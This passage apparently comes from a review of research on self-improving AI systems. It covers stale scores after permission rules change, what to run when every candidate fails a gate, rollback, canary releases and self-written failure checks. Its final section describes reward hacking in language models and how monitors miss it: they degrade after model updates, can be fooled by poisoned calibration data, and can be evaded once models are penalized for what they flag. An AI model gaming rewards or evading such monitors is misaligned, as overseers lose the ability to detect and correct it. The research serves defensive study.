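Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with GPT and Sonnet, using the open-source search program OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They introduced the new rule after eight edits. When the system used stored scores to choose which program to run, it picked an unsafe one in 22 of the 48 histories, all with GPT. It was still picking the same 22 programs after 100 edits, although each of those archives also contained a correct program.

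In one history, the third edit produced a program that relied on the token's version number. Its stored score was 0.10765, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. The ninth and thirteenth edits produced correct programs, yet the third program stayed ranked first, presumably because it lacked some checks and so needed less computation.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes old scores when it adopts a new evaluator. Here the scores went out of date because the permission rules changed, but the gate stayed the same, so nothing triggered their deletion. Re-evaluating with a longer time limit would have helped only if the test included the new rule.

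Zhang and colleagues then took the archives from after 20 edits, retested every stored program, updated the scores and feedback, and let the search continue to 60 edits. All 48 histories ended with a program that was correct on the main tests. In the example above, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written anything new.

A separate set of tests combined events in ways the main tests did not. In these tests, 3 of the 48 final programs were unsafe and 2 others made other mistakes. Without the update, 25 were unsafe and 6 were fully correct. One of the three unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for the token. When it rechecked request A after a permission change, it updated that number, which made its old decision about request B look current.

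New edits can also bring a fault back. In one history where the system retested programs before choosing, the selected program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93. New code was the cause each time.

### What runs and what the editor revises

In each cycle, a loop selects one program to run and one for the editor to start from. Most loops use the incumbent for both, but the two choices have different effects. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in the 72 histories by retesting programs for one choice, both or neither.

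| Programs retested under the new rule | Histories that ended unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Only those given to the editor | 22 |
| Only those chosen to run | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

When the system retested only the programs it ran, the editor still started from an unsafe program 46 out of 432 times. This did no harm on the main tests because none of those programs ran. Retesting before each choice of which program to run increased the number of tests by 23 percent.

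The editor's starting point matters more for repair. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had three weaker editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) try to fix them for six generations. At the end, 14 of the 42 histories were still unsafe when the editors revised the failed program, compared with one when they revised the founder. This is plausibly because an editor revising the failed program has to find the bad assumption in it, which the founder never contained.

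Most of the difference came from Qwen. GPT repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, and Sonnet left one unsafe when revising the failed program and none when revising the founder. The drawback of starting from the founder is that the editor has to find every useful improvement again.

### When every candidate fails

A gate that rejects a bad candidate normally leaves the incumbent running. This is sensible if the incumbent is sound. But suppose the gate tests the incumbent too, and let P be the set of programs, among the incumbent and its candidates, that pass. The usual rule is:

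- If P contains any programs, run the best of them.
- If P is empty, keep the incumbent.

The second line keeps a program that has just failed the test. A stricter gate can't fix this, because it only makes P smaller.

In one experiment with fixed rules, Zhang and colleagues counted 346 generations in which an unsafe program ran even though the gate was using its full set of tests. Each time, the gate had rejected the incumbent and both candidates, but the incumbent had stayed in place. These cases came from only nine starting points, and 345 of them involved Qwen, so they don't show how common the problem is.

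The operators have to decide in advance what should run when nothing passes.

| Rule | What runs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The failed incumbent | Immediately, until a candidate passes |
| Restore the original | The founder | If the founder breaks the current rules |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes today's tests | If no earlier version passes |
| Pause | Nothing | Permitted work stops |

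Zhang and colleagues tested the first two rules on the same failed incumbents and the same candidates from GPT and Sonnet. In the 14 cases where every program failed, keeping the incumbent always left an unsafe program running, while restoring the founder always ended the unsafe actions.

Restoring the original program also protects users while a good editor is still making repairs. GPT eventually repaired all 42 failed programs. When it worked from the failed program, an incorrect program ran in 7 of 252 generations if the system kept the incumbent after a rejection, and in none if the system ran the original instead.

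Many operators would roll back to the last version known to be good. In each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues identified the latest program that had passed all the tests before the rule changed. Under the new rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. Validated rollback therefore retests an old version before restoring it.

Sometimes no old version meets the current requirements. In another 24 histories, Zhang and colleagues introduced a requirement for receipts that every existing program failed, including the founder. The editor produced a valid program within one generation in 23 histories and within two in the other. In the history that took two generations, the keep rule ran an unsafe program while the editor tried again, and the pause rule ran nothing.

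A pause is easier to accept if it covers only the affected action. The library could stop showing restricted records for a few hours and leave the rest of the catalogue open. A hospital might not be able to stop showing patients' records for that long, so it would need a tested fallback, such as having a person approve each request.

### How much of the saving remained

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more efficient the programs became under different rules. For each rule, they ran 288 histories of 12 generations, each starting from a correct founder. In the first two rows of the table, the gate used only half its test categories for the first three generations.

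| Rule | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the incumbent, keep it if all fail | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Revise the founder, keep the incumbent if all fail | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorized actions with a guard | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The 60.9 percent saving includes programs that used fewer resources because they skipped necessary checks, so it overstates the resources that safety required. The guard works like the shields described earlier. It stopped every unauthorized action, but 35 of the programs it guarded still made other mistakes, such as leaving permitted work undone.

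These savings leave out the cost of testing. When each new version handled only one batch of routine work, testing cost more than the better programs saved. Including tests, the total cost under validated rollback was 35 percent below the founder's with 100 batches per version, and 38 percent below with 10,000. A loop that replaces its program every few minutes may therefore spend more on full testing than it saves, while one that keeps each version for a day could easily have a net saving.

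The cost figures count operations, not time or money. The study also assumes that the founder is correct and the tests are accurate. The researchers designed the tasks to include this danger, but when they tried a similar process on existing simulations of airline and retail customer service, unauthorized actions did not become more frequent over generations.

### Noticing that the world has changed

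In the permission study, the new rule came with its documentation and new tests. A live system may get no such notice. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) examined whether programs that agents have improved can at least detect that they are now failing.

The agents wrote programs for five tasks, including playing arcade games, adding and removing servers for an online service, and compiling a daily report from several applications. They improved the programs over several rounds and wrote checks to run at every step. The researchers then changed the environment, for instance by altering what an action did, and let the programs run without the agents.

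The programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did well before the change. Afterward, their checks missed between 52 and 89 percent of the failures in four of the five tasks. In three of those four, a one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7 to 9 percent. When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures it had not noticed.

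The loop kept a new version only if it did the task better, so it did not favor reliable checks. When the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69 to 6 percent in one game and from 95 to 0 percent in the reporting task. Three open models were given the same information, but their checks still missed at least 84 percent of failures.

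Counting successes works only if the program can detect its own failures. It would not have exposed the cached permission, because each unauthorized action looks like a completed request. For restricted records, the library would need a more specific test, such as a separate program that samples the records shown each hour and checks each one with the permission service.

### Canary releases and automatic rollback

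Updates to ordinary software can also fail in ways that tests did not cover. One common method of releasing them is a *canary release*, in which operators send a small share of traffic, perhaps 5 percent, to the candidate while the incumbent serves the rest. Monitoring software compares the two versions' error rates, response times and other measures. If the candidate stays within set limits, its share rises in steps to 100 percent. Otherwise, the system automatically sends all traffic back to the incumbent, which can take seconds because the incumbent is still running.

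This comparison has advantages over a test before release. The candidate faces real requests, only a few users get a bad version, and both versions run at the same time, so a quiet hour helps them equally. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the library's incumbent and candidate both cache permissions, both start to show forbidden records when the rule changes, and the difference between them stays at zero. If the rule changes after the rollout is complete, there is no second version running to compare against.

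A canary release can also miss slow drift. It compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so bio-creep can occur without triggering a rollback. The library could detect it by keeping a few readers on a much older version for several months, provided that version still passes the current tests. This would also help reveal slow harms that an hour-long trial can't measure, such as readers giving up on the site after weeks of poor results.

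Rollback restores an earlier version of the software, but it can't undo what the newer version has already done, such as sending an email or showing someone a restricted record. Where even one mistake would be unacceptable, the library could first test the candidate on copies of real requests and record what it would have done, without letting it act. The library could also hold actions such as outgoing emails for an hour to leave time to cancel them.

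Rolling back a self-rewriting agent requires restoring more than its code. *Exo* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can edit its own program while it works. A separate, protected guardian builds each candidate program and activates it if it passes a check. By default, the only check is that the program builds, though the guardian could also monitor the candidate's behavior for longer.

Exo can separately restore the code, the agent's saved state and the environment in which it works. A fault may remain in any part the operators don't restore. If a customer-service agent has stored the lesson that refunds lead to high ratings, restoring last week's code won't remove that lesson. Exo also keeps the full record of events after a rollback, so the agent can still see that an edit failed. Neither measure removes the limits on reversing effects outside the system.

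### Monitors that outlast the version they were built on

Operators could also monitor a language model's internal activity for signs of metric gaming. When a loop changes the model every few hours, such a monitor is practical only if it still works after an update.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) reports an encouraging result from November, using a method that condenses a model's internal activity into a few variables and learns how they change as the model writes. Qu prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint (a saved version) of a coding model, without training it on examples of gaming written by models. After further training made gaming more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later checkpoint and showed where in the response it occurred. Using the same variables to steer the model's output suppressed gaming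 while preserving honest, successful answers.

This suggests operators may be able to detect a new kind of cheating without having seen it first. But the two checkpoints came from the same model, and a live loop may make hundreds of updates or switch to a different model.

An update can also change how often a monitor raises false alarms at a given threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested simple monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests, rather than metric gaming. They set each monitor to flag 1 percent of harmless requests, then replaced the model with an updated one. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

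The monitors still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many more harmless requests cross the threshold. Operators who check only the ranking would miss the problem.

Shire and Kim could restore the intended rate by running a stored set of harmless requests through the new model and resetting the threshold. The file of stored requests must then also be protected. When they replaced 1 percent of the stored requests with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset monitors caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful requests.

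Training can also make gaming harder to detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that if developers penalize whatever a monitor flags, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training can therefore miss cheating later. A gate that rejects flagged candidates could have a similar effect, because the candidates that pass would include those whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

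Detection may decline even without such a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, using models that other researchers had trained to game rewards. The monitors looked for hidden influences on coding decisions, not for gaming itself. Their detection rate fell from 75 to 25 percent over 1,200 training steps for the small OLMo 7B, but rose from 88 to 94 percent over 350 steps for the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The samples were small, so the decline is only suggestive.

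Hu and colleagues propose a method that, when the monitor detects gaming, confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of weights, which the developers remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even kinds of gaming that the monitors did not detect. The method works on weights, so it does not directly help a loop that rewrites only prompts or code.
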